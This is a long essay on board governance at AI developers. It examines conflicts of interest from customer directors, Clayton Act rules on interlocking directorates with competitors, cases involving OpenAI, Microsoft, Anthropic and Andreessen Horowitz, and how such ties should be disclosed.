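Whether a customer director pushes for faster or slower releases depends on the customer. Most would probably want a new model sooner, even if that meant less testing, but banks have more reason to be cautious. A bank whose assistant gives two million wrong answers has to deal with the complaints and with its regulator, which is why BNY runs its own release checks. A start-up that has promised its investors a product built on the next model has much more to gain from speed. A cautious customer may even slow releases down, but it will be guarding against its own losses. It may give less weight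 to harm to people outside its business, which is one reason to keep votes on release away from directors with a commercial stake.

The objection I find hardest to answer on behalf of customer directors concerns representation.

OpenAI says it has more than a million business customers, and a bank with 46,000 employees has little in common with most of them. Sometimes their interests are directly opposed. When computing capacity is short, guaranteeing it to a large customer leaves less for small ones, and volume discounts help only large customers.

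The people affected by these systems have even less connection to the board. Nubank is testing an OpenAI model that examines transactions and documents for signs of fraud. If it wrongly flags someone's account, that person is Nubank's customer, not OpenAI's. Vélez has some reason to care, because Nubank could lose the account, but he also benefits from a cheap system that catches more fraud, even if it makes some mistakes.

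Directors have a legal duty of loyalty to the whole company or to its mission, however they were chosen. Defenders of customer seats can therefore reply that no director represents anyone, so Vince's inability to speak for small start-ups is no objection. But the same duty undercuts Altman's argument that customers should be "represented". A director who pushes for customers' interests against the company's breaches it, so a customer director is useful only for what they know. The board should ask whether it could get the same knowledge from someone who has no contract with the company.

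### Research on customer and supplier directors

Economists and management researchers have studied directors like these for more than a decade, mostly by comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. In *Board Expertise*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) looked at directors who were also officers or directors of companies in industries that supply the firm's industry or buy from it. Competition law generally keeps a company from recruiting directors from direct rivals, as Dass and colleagues explained in their summary, so people from neighbouring industries are the next best source of current knowledge.

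They found that such directors had a significant effect on the firm's value and performance, especially where the firm had trouble getting information about those industries. Firms with these directors coped better with shocks to their industry and had shorter cash conversion cycles, meaning less time passed between paying for supplies and collecting from customers.

Two features of the study limit what an AI developer can learn from it. Firms with more market power were more likely to have directors from related industries, and powerful firms tend to be worth more anyway, so it is hard to separate the directors' contribution from the firms' own strength. The study also classified directors by industry, so a director could count even if their company had never bought anything from the firm. It therefore supports appointing someone who knows banking, but doesn't show that the person's bank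 should be a customer. A company like OpenAI sells to almost every industry, so nearly any outside executive on its board would count as a director from a related industry.

*Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* links having more of these directors to more accurate forecasts by management, particularly when the firm faces more uncertainty. The link also held where the directors were unlikely to be monitoring managers, which suggests that they help by giving advice. Better forecasts would be valuable to AI developers, which commit to computing contracts years before they know what demand will be. But this finding does not support the claim that customers are a counterweight to management.

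Kristina Minnick and Kartik Raman studied a different benefit of a board seat, which is that it may ease what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $20 million rebuilding its software around one developer's model, and the work would be nearly worthless with any other. The developer can then raise its price, because the customer would lose the $20 million by leaving. A customer that foresees this will spend less on the rebuild, and both companies lose a profitable project. A board seat may help by letting the customer see what the developer is planning and object before the price goes up.

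The evidence fits that account. *Board composition and contracting frictions* (Minnick and Raman, 2014) found that firms were more likely to have a customer or supplier on the board if that company had invested more in assets specific to the relationship. After accounting for how firms choose their directors, it also found that customers and suppliers that were more likely to serve on the board invested more. Both results were stronger when the outside company relied on the firm, when the two often cited each other's patents, and when the firm was in financial distress. The published version, *Board Composition and Relationship‐Specific Investments by Customers and Suppliers* (Minnick and Raman, 2017), reports that investment rose after the appointment and that the results were stronger at firms with poorer financial reporting.

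A board will find it hard to get the benefit of a customer director without the conflict of interest. A seat does most to encourage investment when the customer depends on the firm, but a dependent customer also has the most to gain from swaying the firm's decisions. The marketing association's article found that a customer's executive was more valuable as a director than someone who only sat on the customer's board, but the executive also has the stronger loyalty to the customer.

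BNY shows how the theory applies to AI. Its Eliza platform runs models from several developers, and four days before OpenAI published its customer story, Google Cloud (2025) announced that BNY was adding Gemini Enterprise to the platform. The same BNY executive, Sarthak Pattanaik, praised both suppliers. A bank that can switch to another developer's models has less to fear from a price rise, so it doesn't need a board seat to protect its investment and has less reason to misuse one. A start-up whose only product depends on OpenAI does need that protection, but it also has more reason to misuse the seat.

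In the marketing association's article, 92 percent of the customers on suppliers' boards counted as independent, and at most of the suppliers these customers brought in less than 1 percent of revenue. The article presents these figures as reassurance about conflicts of interest, but like Nasdaq's test, they measure the customer's importance to the supplier and leave out how much the customer has at stake.

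Newer research has mostly confirmed the benefits and examined the drawbacks more closely. A study of suppliers and buyers that share a director, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), found that the suppliers' research spending followed the buyer's growth opportunities more closely. That is good for a parts maker designing a component for one car company, but a developer whose models serve a million businesses may serve the others less well if it shifts its research towards one customer's plans. *Supply chain representation on the board of directors and firm performance* (Barker, Hofer and Dobrzykowski, 2024) weighs the gains from a closer relationship against the risk that directors will serve their main employer at the expense of the shareholders.

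There is also evidence that companies can get some of the benefit of a board seat without one. Dasgupta, Zhang and Zhu (2020) found that suppliers did more innovative work specific to a customer when their managers and directors had social connections to the customer's, and when those connections were stronger. They tested whether the connections were the cause by looking at what happened when retirements and deaths broke them. If much of the benefit comes from personal trust, regular meetings between the two companies' executives might provide a good part of it without giving anyone access to board papers.

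All of this research is about whether customer and supplier directors are good for the companies involved. A public benefit corporation or a charity also has to consider how such directors affect other people, and higher investment by customers is not evidence that those people are better off.

### Advisory councils, observers and the clearing house rule

A customer advisory council is a standing group of customers that meets the developer's managers a few times a year, usually under a confidentiality agreement. It can have 20 members, while a board has room for only one or two customers, so it can include a bank, a hospital, a school district and a five-person start-up. Customers can send the people who run their AI systems instead of their chief executives. Members owe the developer no duty of loyalty, so they can argue openly for lower prices or for longer notice before the developer withdraws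 a model.

Management normally picks a customer council's members, sets its agenda and decides what the board hears. A council run that way gives no protection against executives who want to hide bad news. The board could fix much of this by choosing some of the members itself and meeting the council's chair twice a year without management present. The developer would also need to stop members who compete with one another from discussing their prices and plans, because those discussions could break competition law.

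Making the customer a nonvoting observer instead of a director leaves most of the dangers described above in place. Those dangers come mainly from information and influence, and an observer can still read the board papers and join the discussion. Losing the vote changes little, since one vote seldom decides anything on a board of eight or more. Observers also don't normally owe a director's duty of loyalty, so the developer has to rely on a contract to keep them from using what they learn, and their presence can weaken the confidentiality of legal advice.

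US clearing houses are a more useful model, because regulators require them to listen to their users. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a securities trade and completes the deal if one of them fails. Its members, mostly banks and brokers, pay into a common fund. If one member collapses owing more than it put in, the clearing house can use the other members' money, so they have a direct stake in how carefully it manages risk.

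SEC rule 17ad-25, adopted for these companies in November 2023, requires a majority of the board to be independent, or at least 34 percent if members hold most of the votes. It guarantees users a place on a risk management committee rather than on the board itself. The committee must always include representatives of both owners and members, and its membership must change regularly. The board must also regularly seek the views of members and "other relevant stakeholders" on important developments in risk and operations, and document how it considered those views.

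An AI developer could copy most of this without any regulator telling it to. A committee with rotating customer members could advise the board on reliability, security and the withdrawal of old models, while most directors had no commercial tie to the company. The written record would let someone check later whether the board had listened. But the two cases differ in who bears the losses. Clearing house members pay when risk management fails, which gives them a reason to be careful. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Customers could not represent them, so the "other relevant stakeholders" would need to include these people or someone speaking for them.

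### When a seat is easier or harder to defend

A board considering a customer for a seat should first write down what it needs to know and can't learn another way. For example, it might need to know how large banks test AI systems before relying on them, which a recently retired bank executive might be able to explain without the conflict of a current contract. If the board needs a serving executive, the appointment is easier to defend when the executive's company uses several developers' models, pays standard prices, could switch to another developer within months and doesn't sell a competing product.

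The decision also depends on who else is on the board. If one customer on a ten-person board steps out of a discussion, nine directors remain, whereas D'Angelo's recusal from OpenAI's three-person board would have left two. Adding more customers makes some conflicts worse. If Quora still buys OpenAI's models, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince all run companies that gain when OpenAI cuts its prices to businesses, so three directors would share the same bias on pricing. Before appointing another customer, a board that already has several should count how many directors would be left to vote on pricing if all the customers recused themselves.

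On these tests, Vince's seat is easier to defend than Vélez's. BNY has other suppliers and had its contract before he joined the board, though the early access in that contract will need scrutiny at renewal. Nubank both buys from OpenAI and sends it subscribers, so Vélez has an interest in OpenAI's consumer business as well as in the prices it charges businesses. His seat would be easier to defend if OpenAI disclosed who pays for the free subscriptions.

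## Handling directors and observers tied to competitors

A board can decide for itself whether to accept a customer as a director, but US law may forbid the appointment if the customer's company also competes with the developer. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, prohibits most interlocking directorates, in which the same person serves on the boards of two competing companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. The law has exceptions for small overlaps, but AI developers enter new markets so quickly that a lawful board seat can become unlawful within a year or two.

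### What Section 8 prohibits

The ban, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who is a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. An officer here means someone the board elects or chooses, such as a chief executive. The ban also covers someone who runs one company and is a director of the other.

Each corporation's "capital, surplus, and undivided profits" must also be above a threshold. This measure is roughly the money shareholders have put in plus the profits the company has kept. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts the threshold every year, and the 2026 figure of $54,402,000 took effect on 16 January, according to Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026). Every frontier developer is far above the threshold, and one large funding round can lift a start-up over it.

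Two companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break the antitrust laws. For example, two companies that sell chatbots to the same consumers would break those laws by agreeing on a price. A developer and a bank that uses its models for customer service don't compete, so the ban does not affect an ordinary customer director. But a customer that also competes with the developer is not exempt.

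The exceptions depend on "competitive sales", meaning a company's gross revenue from products it sells in competition with the other company, in its last completed fiscal year. The interlock is lawful if any one of these is true:

- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200;
- either company's competitive sales are below 2 percent of its own total sales;
- both companies' competitive sales are below 4 percent of their own total sales.

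If no exception applies, an interlock is a violation as soon as it exists, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, and nobody has to prove that it harmed competition. Recusal therefore does not cure a prohibited interlock, and neither does withholding board papers. A director who leaves the room whenever chatbots come up, and never votes on them, is still serving both companies, which is what the law bans.

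The consequences of illegally sharing a director with a competitor are mild. The FTC can order a company to remove the director, but the person usually resigns from one of the two boards, according to Koley Jessen's *DOJ Pursues Active Enforcement Against Interlocking Directorates*. Private plaintiffs can also sue, though Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows that this is hard once the director has left.

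### A director with a competing chatbot

Suppose a developer has $60 billion in yearly revenue, $20 billion of it from its own chatbot. One of its directors is the chief executive of a software company with $200 million in revenue and $150 million in capital and retained profits. That company's chatbot service runs on the developer's models and brings in $40 million.

The director is an officer of one corporation and a director of the other. Both corporations are above the size threshold and sell chatbot subscriptions to the public. The software company's competitive sales are 20 percent of its total and the developer's are a third, so no exception applies and the director has to give up one of the positions. This is true even if the software company pays most of the $40 million back to the developer for the use of its models, because competitive sales are measured by gross revenue.

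Smaller overlaps give different results. In each case below, the two companies' total sales stay the same.

| Software company's competitive sales | Developer's competitive sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (20%) | $20 billion (33%) | Prohibited |
| $5 million (2.5%) | $20 billion (33%) | Lawful, because $5 million is below the dollar threshold |
| $40 million (20%) | $600 million (1%) | Lawful, because the developer's share is below 2% |
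| $7 million (3.5%) | $1.8 billion (3%) | Lawful, because both shares are below 4% |

The 2 percent exception allows large companies a lot of competing sales. This developer could have almost $1.2 billion in competing sales before the ban applied, even if the software company earned all its money from the same product. A free chatbot with 50 million users and no revenue falls under the dollar exception, though its owner might learn a great deal from a rival's board papers.

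The two companies could also disagree about which products compete. If all consumer chatbots compete with each other, the developer's whole $20 billion counts. If the software company's service competes only with others that offer models from several developers, the developer may have no competing sales. The director has an interest in the narrower definition, so the board should ask its own lawyer to decide. Outsiders can't apply the test to Adam D'Angelo's roles at OpenAI and Quora, because Quora hasn't published sales for its chatbot service, Poe.

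### The one-year grace period

A director who was eligible when elected can stay for one year after becoming ineligible. If the developer launched its first chatbot after the software executive joined its board, the executive would have a year from the launch to leave.

The delay may be longer than a year, since competitive sales are measured over the last completed fiscal year. A developer that launches its first chatbot in March 2026 has no competitive sales in its 2025 accounts, so the interlock stays lawful until its 2026 accounts close in December. If the one-year grace period starts then, the director could remain until the end of 2027 and might by then have read nearly two years of plans for a product that competes with their own company's.

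The grace period may offer less protection to directors who face election every year. It covers a person who was eligible "at the time of his election", but it is unclear whether a director still qualifies if shareholders re-elect them after the overlap arises. A cautious board would treat the next election as the deadline.

### Musk's claim against OpenAI and Microsoft

Section 8 refers to a "person", which leaves open whether a company breaks the law by sending different people to two competitors' boards, and whether a board observer counts as a director. Both questions came up when Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

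Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 named Reid Hoffman, who had been a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI for about five years, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Both had left OpenAI by the time Musk filed the amended complaint.

In their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that a company can violate Section 8 by choosing someone to serve on a competitor's board as its agent. Whether it does depends on the facts of each case, mainly on whether the company is in effect serving as a director through that person. The agencies took no position on the facts of the case before the court.

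The agencies also argued that nobody can escape liability by attending as an observer, but they said only that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances". Their example was a company that asks someone else to observe a meeting that Section 8 would bar its own people from attending. This position is narrower than a ban on every observer from a competitor, although the law firm Cadwalader summarised it as applying the same prohibitions to observers as to directors.

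The agencies said that a resignation does not by itself end a claim. The person might take a similar seat later, and the company may still hold confidential information it got through the interlock. The second concern is especially relevant to AI because a developer's plan for its next model can stay valuable to a rival for months after the director leaves.

The agencies also argued that interlocks can be an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act, which is broader than Section 8. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said he would have left that argument out, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported his statement. But both Republicans agreed to the filing, and Ferguson became FTC chair later that month. Cadwalader expected the agencies to keep their position on interlocks between competitors under the new administration.

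At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later she dismissed the claim without deciding whether either position had been illegal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives a procedural reason. Someone who asks a court to stop an illegal arrangement must show that it is causing harm or is about to, and both interlocks had ended at least four months before Musk made the claim. Musk had news articles suggesting that Hoffman was unhappy about leaving OpenAI, but no evidence that Hoffman was coming back.

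The agencies had relied on older cases in which courts let claims continue after a director resigned. The judge replied that in one case the director resigned after the lawsuit began, and that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from following another. Her ruling makes it hard for a competitor to sue over an interlock it discovers late. It offers less protection against the FTC, which can bring its own complaints, and it left the question of observers unanswered.

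Musk might have lost on the merits too. Microsoft's revenue was about $198 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2022. If less than about $4 billion of that came from sales that competed with OpenAI, the 2 percent exception would have made Hoffman's position lawful when he left.

### Enforcement since 2025

The agencies have kept enforcing Section 8, mostly against investment firms. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the FTC announced in September 2025 that three directors had resigned from Sevita Health after it objected to them also serving on the board of Beacon Specialized Living Services. Both companies serve people with intellectual and developmental disabilities and share private equity ownership, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Continues Clayton Section 8 Enforcement Efforts on Interlocking Directorates* (2025).

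In a case closer to AI, the Justice Department had been investigating the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for nearly a year, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026). The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies sell software that helps businesses collect and analyse data. The department had made no decision by August and could still drop the matter.

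The investigation will test whether one firm can count as serving on two boards when a different partner sits on each. The Justice Department has long held that it can. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* reports that seven directors left five boards in 2022, and five left four boards in 2023, after the department turned its attention to private equity firms.

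The firm has a reasonable point about timing. Databricks and Fivetran were not yet competitors when it invested, according to CFi.CN's *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026), a Chinese report on the case. Databricks later released Lakeflow, which does much of what Fivetran's product does. An information barrier between the partners might help the firm argue that neither was acting on its behalf, but it would be useless if one person held both seats.

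The agencies have several ways to discover an interlock. They find them through tips, academic studies and their own monitoring, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and companies that report a planned merger must now supply information about their officers and directors. The Andreessen Horowitz investigation began around the time the department was reviewing Fivetran's purchase of dbt Labs, where Casado also had a board seat.

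### Whether shared directors weaken competition

Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, reports the largest recent count of such ties. It comes from *Anticompetitive Directors*, a study by Lane Miles, Mark Lemley and Rory Van Loo that covers more than 75,000 companies in PitchBook data. The study found 1,777 cases in which one person sat on the boards of two direct competitors, involving 2,309 companies, or about 3 percent of those in the data. Cases in which two employees of the same investment firm sat on competing boards were more common, at 4,632. Of the people on competing boards, 65 percent led investment funds with money in those companies.

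These figures show how common the ties are, but not how they affect prices or products. Not every tie is illegal, and it is hard to tell which ones are, because the exceptions depend on sales figures that private companies rarely publish.

Lemley expects harm because a director shared by two competitors owes duties to both, and so avoids encouraging either to hurt the other. The director could also encourage the two to merge, which would end the competition. Partners of the venture firm Sequoia sat on the boards of DoorDash and Instacart when DoorDash agreed to buy its rival for $17 billion. That fits his concern, but the companies had other reasons to combine and had already discussed combining in 2021.

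Better evidence of an effect comes from Italy, which barred banks from sharing directors in 2011. In *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking*, Guglielmo Barone, Fabiano Schivardi and Enrico Sette found that after the ban, interest rates at banks that had shared directors fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to rates at other banks lending to the same firms. That saves a business €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The effect may not carry over to AI developers, whose products are harder to compare than loans and change every few months.

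Investors reply that shared directors are a normal result of how venture capital works. A firm learns a field by backing several start-ups in it, the start-ups want that knowledge on their boards, and some later grow into each other's markets. This explains why the ties arise and is a fair argument for allowing time to end them, but it doesn't answer Lemley's objection once the companies compete.

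### Departures from the boards of OpenAI and Figma

Holden Karnofsky, founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021. Loeber notes that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. Section 8 doesn't cover spouses, so the law would not have required him to leave. Leaving was still the right decision, because no recusal policy can stop two people who live together from knowing roughly what each other is working on.

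Hoffman left OpenAI's board in January 2023, according to his LinkedIn profile, or in March, according to the court order. He no longer served both OpenAI and Microsoft, but he stayed on Microsoft's board as it built its own AI assistants, and he had co-founded Inflection, which made a free chatbot called Pi. Pi brought in little or no revenue, so the exception for small sales probably covered him.

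In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. Hoffman was a Microsoft director and a co-founder of Inflection. That kind of conflict comes under the duty of loyalty, not Section 8.

Microsoft got its observer seat at OpenAI after Sam Altman's return as chief executive and gave it up in July 2024, saying it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI's new board had made good progress. Musk alleged in his complaint that antitrust regulators had begun to investigate, though the judge noted that he had given no concrete evidence of their suspicions. Earlier in July, reporters had learned that Apple would also get an observer seat, to be held by App Store head Phil Schiller, as part of its agreement to put ChatGPT on iPhones. Apple dropped the plan within days, and OpenAI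 said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

Partner meetings are probably better than observer seats, because OpenAI can decide what to show a partner that also competes with it, while an observer normally gets the same papers as the directors. But the meetings need an agenda and a lawyer present, because competitors can exchange sensitive plans there as easily as in a boardroom.

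Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who joined Anthropic as chief product officer in 2024, reportedly left the board of the design software company Figma in 2026, amid reports that Anthropic was about to release a competing design tool. Figma had built features on Anthropic's models, so an executive of the AI developer sat on a customer's board, and the developer then moved into the customer's market. If the reports are right, he left before Anthropic had any competing sales and before Section 8 could have required him to leave. But he may already have seen Figma's plans for products that Anthropic would compete with.

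### Marc Andreessen at Meta

Marc Andreessen has been a director of Meta since 2008. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded, has invested in developers that compete with Meta's AI, including OpenAI and Mistral. It has also invested heavily in other AI companies. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* describes the sale of the coding tool Cursor to SpaceX and Stripe's agreement to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

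Andreessen's seat on Meta's board doesn't violate Section 8 merely because his firm has invested in Meta's rivals, since owning shares in a company is different from serving as its director. If one of his partners joined the board of a competing AI developer, the firm would face the same question as it does over Databricks and Fivetran. Even then, Meta might qualify for the 2 percent exception. It had about $200 billion in revenue in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so its AI products could bring in almost $4 billion and still fall below the limit.

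The conflict under the duty of loyalty is harder to dismiss. Meta's directors hear about its AI spending and product plans, which could help Andreessen's firm decide which of Meta's competitors to fund. Hoffman said he left OpenAI's board because of conflicts with his investments, while Andreessen has stayed on Meta's. OpenAI sells little except AI, so Hoffman would have had to leave the room for most of its important decisions. Meta also has a large advertising business, and its board can discuss much of that business without involving the investments of Andreessen's firm.

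### Anthropic's nonvoting shares

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity, compete with it in AI models and own large stakes in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the two companies to hold about 28.4 percent combined after its share sale. Investors with stakes that large would normally expect a board seat or at least an observer.

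Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and is selling only one, Class A, to the public. Each Class A share has one vote. The cloud companies Amazon and Google hold the Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no vote. They therefore share in Anthropic's profits without helping to elect its directors, and neither has a representative among the directors that Anthropic has named.

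According to Anthropic's filing, a Class N share generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Without this rule, the shares might sell for less because the buyer would get no vote. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the new owners would gain votes that Amazon never had, but they still couldn't outvote the founders' Class F share.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. This is below the projected 14.7 percent, so the cap must measure the stake differently or allow exceptions. Rijo also describes a class of voting stock for employees, who lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

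Nonvoting shares keep competitors off the board but don't remove their influence. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's reaching revenue targets, according to Rijo. An executive who needs that money has a reason to favour faster sales, even if Google has no one on the board. Anthropic has withheld the targets from the public version of the contract, so outside investors can't judge how strong the pressure is. Anthropic's directors should see the targets before they approve a budget or release schedule that depends on the funding.

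### Choosing between recusal, an information barrier and resignation

The board's lawyer should apply Section 8 of the Clayton Act first, using both companies' sales figures. If no exception applies, the director has to leave one of the companies, preferably before the next election, and the board shouldn't spend time designing a recusal.

If the overlap is lawful, the right response depends on how much of the board's work it affects. When the conflict is over a decision that the board can identify in advance, such as a bid for a start-up that the director's company also wants to buy, it is enough for the director to recuse themselves and the secretary to withhold the papers on that decision. When the two companies compete in a single product line, the board needs a standing information barrier around that product, which will work only if the board can keep papers and discussions about the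 product separate from the rest.

A director should resign when the overlap reaches general pricing, the research plan or the choice of chief executive, since these affect almost everything else the board discusses. To measure the overlap, the secretary can mark every item on the past year's agendas that the director would have had to miss. If those items took up more than about a quarter of the board's time, the director can no longer do the job properly. A quarter is arbitrary, and another board might choose a third, but a board should set its limit before it has a particular colleague in mind. The same limit should apply to observers.

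## Disclosing a conflict, and what disclosure changes

Recusal, information barriers and resignation all start with someone telling the board about a tie. In 2023 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would handle conflicts through "full disclosure", but he did not say who would be told. Fellow directors can exclude a colleague from a decision, regulators can investigate, and shareholders can vote or sell. The public can complain but can do little else. These four groups need different facts at different times.

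### What fellow directors should know

Fellow directors need the most detail about a conflict because they decide whether their colleague can take part. They should have it before the colleague is appointed, whenever the director's outside interest changes, and at the start of any meeting whose agenda touches that interest. The reminder at meetings is useful even when the company keeps a register of interests, because few directors remember an entry made months earlier.

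The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a sample conflict of interest policy for charities that covers a point Altman left open. Under this policy, a director discloses the interest and all material facts, then leaves while the others decide whether it is a conflict. The minutes record the director's name, the interest and the board's decision.

Vague disclosure makes that decision difficult. "Chief executive of a software company that uses our products" doesn't show whether a price rise would barely affect the company or force it to close. The table shows a fuller entry for an imaginary customer with $2 billion in yearly revenue, whose chief executive sits on the board of a developer with $60 billion.

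| Fact | Model entry | Who else should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Chief executive since 2019; director of the developer since June 2025 | Everyone |
| Annual spending | $100 million last year, up from $60 million; 5 percent of the customer's revenue and 0.17 percent of the developer's | Shareholders; the public, as a range |
| Contract terms | Ends 30 June 2028; minimum purchase of $80 million a year; 12 percent discount, against 10 percent for similar customers; new models four weeks early | Everyone, except for the discount |
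| Dependence on the models | Products that run on them bring in 35 percent of the customer's revenue; switching would take nine months and cost $40 million | Shareholders, in summary |
| Competing products | A coding assistant with $30 million in yearly sales | Everyone |
| Personal shareholding | 3 percent of the customer, worth $300 million and most of the director's wealth | Shareholders |
| Board subjects affected | Business pricing, computing capacity, coding tools, the customer's own contract | Everyone |
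| Last check | Secretary compared the entry with billing records on 2 November 2026 | Nobody |

The discount is two percentage points larger than similar customers get, which saves the customer about $2.3 million a year. The board would want to know who agreed to it, and whether they did so before or after the director joined.

The personal shareholding shows what a decision is worth to the director. If the developer cut its prices by 10 percent, the customer would save $10 million a year. If investors value the customer at 20 times its yearly profit, then, ignoring tax, the saving would add $200 million to the customer's value and $6 million to the value of the director's own shares, which is much more than a director's fee.

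The chief executive of a listed company already has to publish their shareholding in it, so they have a weak case for objecting that an entry like this exposes their private finances. Commercial secrecy is a better objection. If the developer published the 12 percent discount, every other customer would ask for it, and this customer's rivals would learn something about its costs. The public version can therefore give spending as a range, such as $50 million to $150 million, and leave out the discount. It should still include early access, because the customer's competitors have no other way to find out about it.

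### What shareholders get

Item 404 requires a listed US company to tell shareholders each year about any deal over $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. The company must name the director, explain the interest, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the director's share of it. It must also describe its policy for reviewing such deals and say whether the policy is in writing. These disclosures normally appear in the documents the company sends out before the annual meeting.

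The rule does not specifically require a company to disclose the contract's length, any early access or the customer's dependence on the product. The company has to include these only if it thinks they are material to investors. A disclosure could therefore comply fully and still omit most of the model entry.

A second SEC rule, Item 407, covers smaller ties. The company must say which directors it considers independent and describe, by type, any other relationships the board considered in deciding this, but it doesn't have to give amounts. Companies typically write that the board considered ordinary purchases by a company where the director is an executive, which at least confirms that the director's employer is a customer.

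Disclosure comes sooner for new directors. A listed company that appoints a director between shareholder meetings has four business days to file a notice with the SEC, and the notice must include any deals that Item 404 covers. If Anthropic's trust appointed the chief executive of a large customer tomorrow, investors would know about a reportable contract within a week. Anthropic was still private when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis in April, so it had no such duty.

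Investors in a private company have no right to any of this unless their contracts provide it. A large investor may negotiate access to the register, but an employee with a few thousand shares probably won't.

### What regulators and the public get

The SEC receives the same documents as shareholders, but can get them earlier and ask for changes. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, nearly five months before investors saw the public version. Companies must publish such drafts at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors, so anyone can compare the versions and see whether the company expanded or cut its description of a director's tie.

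The SEC staff's letters to Anthropic would show whether the staff questioned the company about any director's independence. The staff publish such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration had taken effect on 18 November, so the letters could appear from mid-December.

California charities file an annual registration form with the state attorney general. It asks whether the charity had any contract or other financial transaction with a director, or with an entity in which a director had "any financial interest". If the answer is yes, the charity must explain. Competition regulators have no yearly form on which companies report shared directors.

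The public mostly learns about directors from appointment notices. When Chris Liddell joined its board, Anthropic said that he was also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Council on Foreign Relations. In March 2024, OpenAI gave the same kind of information about three new directors, Fidji Simo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman. Desmond-Hellmann was on Pfizer's board, and Seligman was on the boards of Paramount Global and two other companies.

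A list of directors' jobs shows where conflicts might arise, but not whether they exist. Paramount, for example, owns films and television programmes, so it has an interest in how AI developers use copyrighted work. OpenAI did not say whether it had any dealings with Paramount, or whether Seligman would step out of discussions about training data. Outside directories add little. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, identifies Narasimhan as "CEO of Novartis" and Yasmin Razavi by her investment firm's name.

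Two more sentences could improve an appointment notice, one on whether the director's company buys from, sells to or competes with the developer, and one on which decisions the director will stay out of. The OpenAI Foundation nearly did this when it explained how Paul Christiano would handle his government job, but it gave no similar explanation for the two bankers it had appointed two months earlier.

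### OpenAI's conflict of interest policy

OpenAI said in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy. It announced this alongside the results of a review of Altman's firing by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created more board committees.

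OpenAI did not include the policy in the announcement or explain what had been wrong with the old one, and it does not appear to have published the text since. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy settles the points that Altman left vague in his 2023 post.

OpenAI's summary of the review also left out Quora. WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to customers. This is some evidence against the theory that D'Angelo acted to protect Poe. But the board, which still included D'Angelo, released only a summary and didn't disclose in it whether the lawyers had looked at his conflict.

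For years, OpenAI told the IRS that any member of the public could get copies of its governing documents, financial statements and conflict of interest policy. Paresh Dave asked for them and received only a limited financial statement, as he reported for WIRED in *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). OpenAI told him that it had stopped giving out the other documents in 2022. His article appeared less than two months before OpenAI announced the stronger policy, so the company had a recent reason to publish that policy and chose not to.

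Listed companies routinely publish the general rules of their conflict-of-interest policies, and OpenAI could do the same with little downside. There are good reasons to keep some parts of a policy private, such as those that name individuals, but these reasons don't apply to the general rules.

### What the nonprofit's tax return requires

Most US charities must file a yearly return, Form 990, and let the public see it. On the form, a charity must state whether it has a written conflict of interest policy, whether directors must report their interests every year, and whether it regularly monitors and enforces the policy. If it does monitor and enforce the policy, it must describe how. It must also state whether it made the policy available to the public, and OpenAI made its old promise in answer to that question.

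These are only questions on a form. Federal tax law doesn't require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy, and a charity that keeps its policy secret can say so and still comply.

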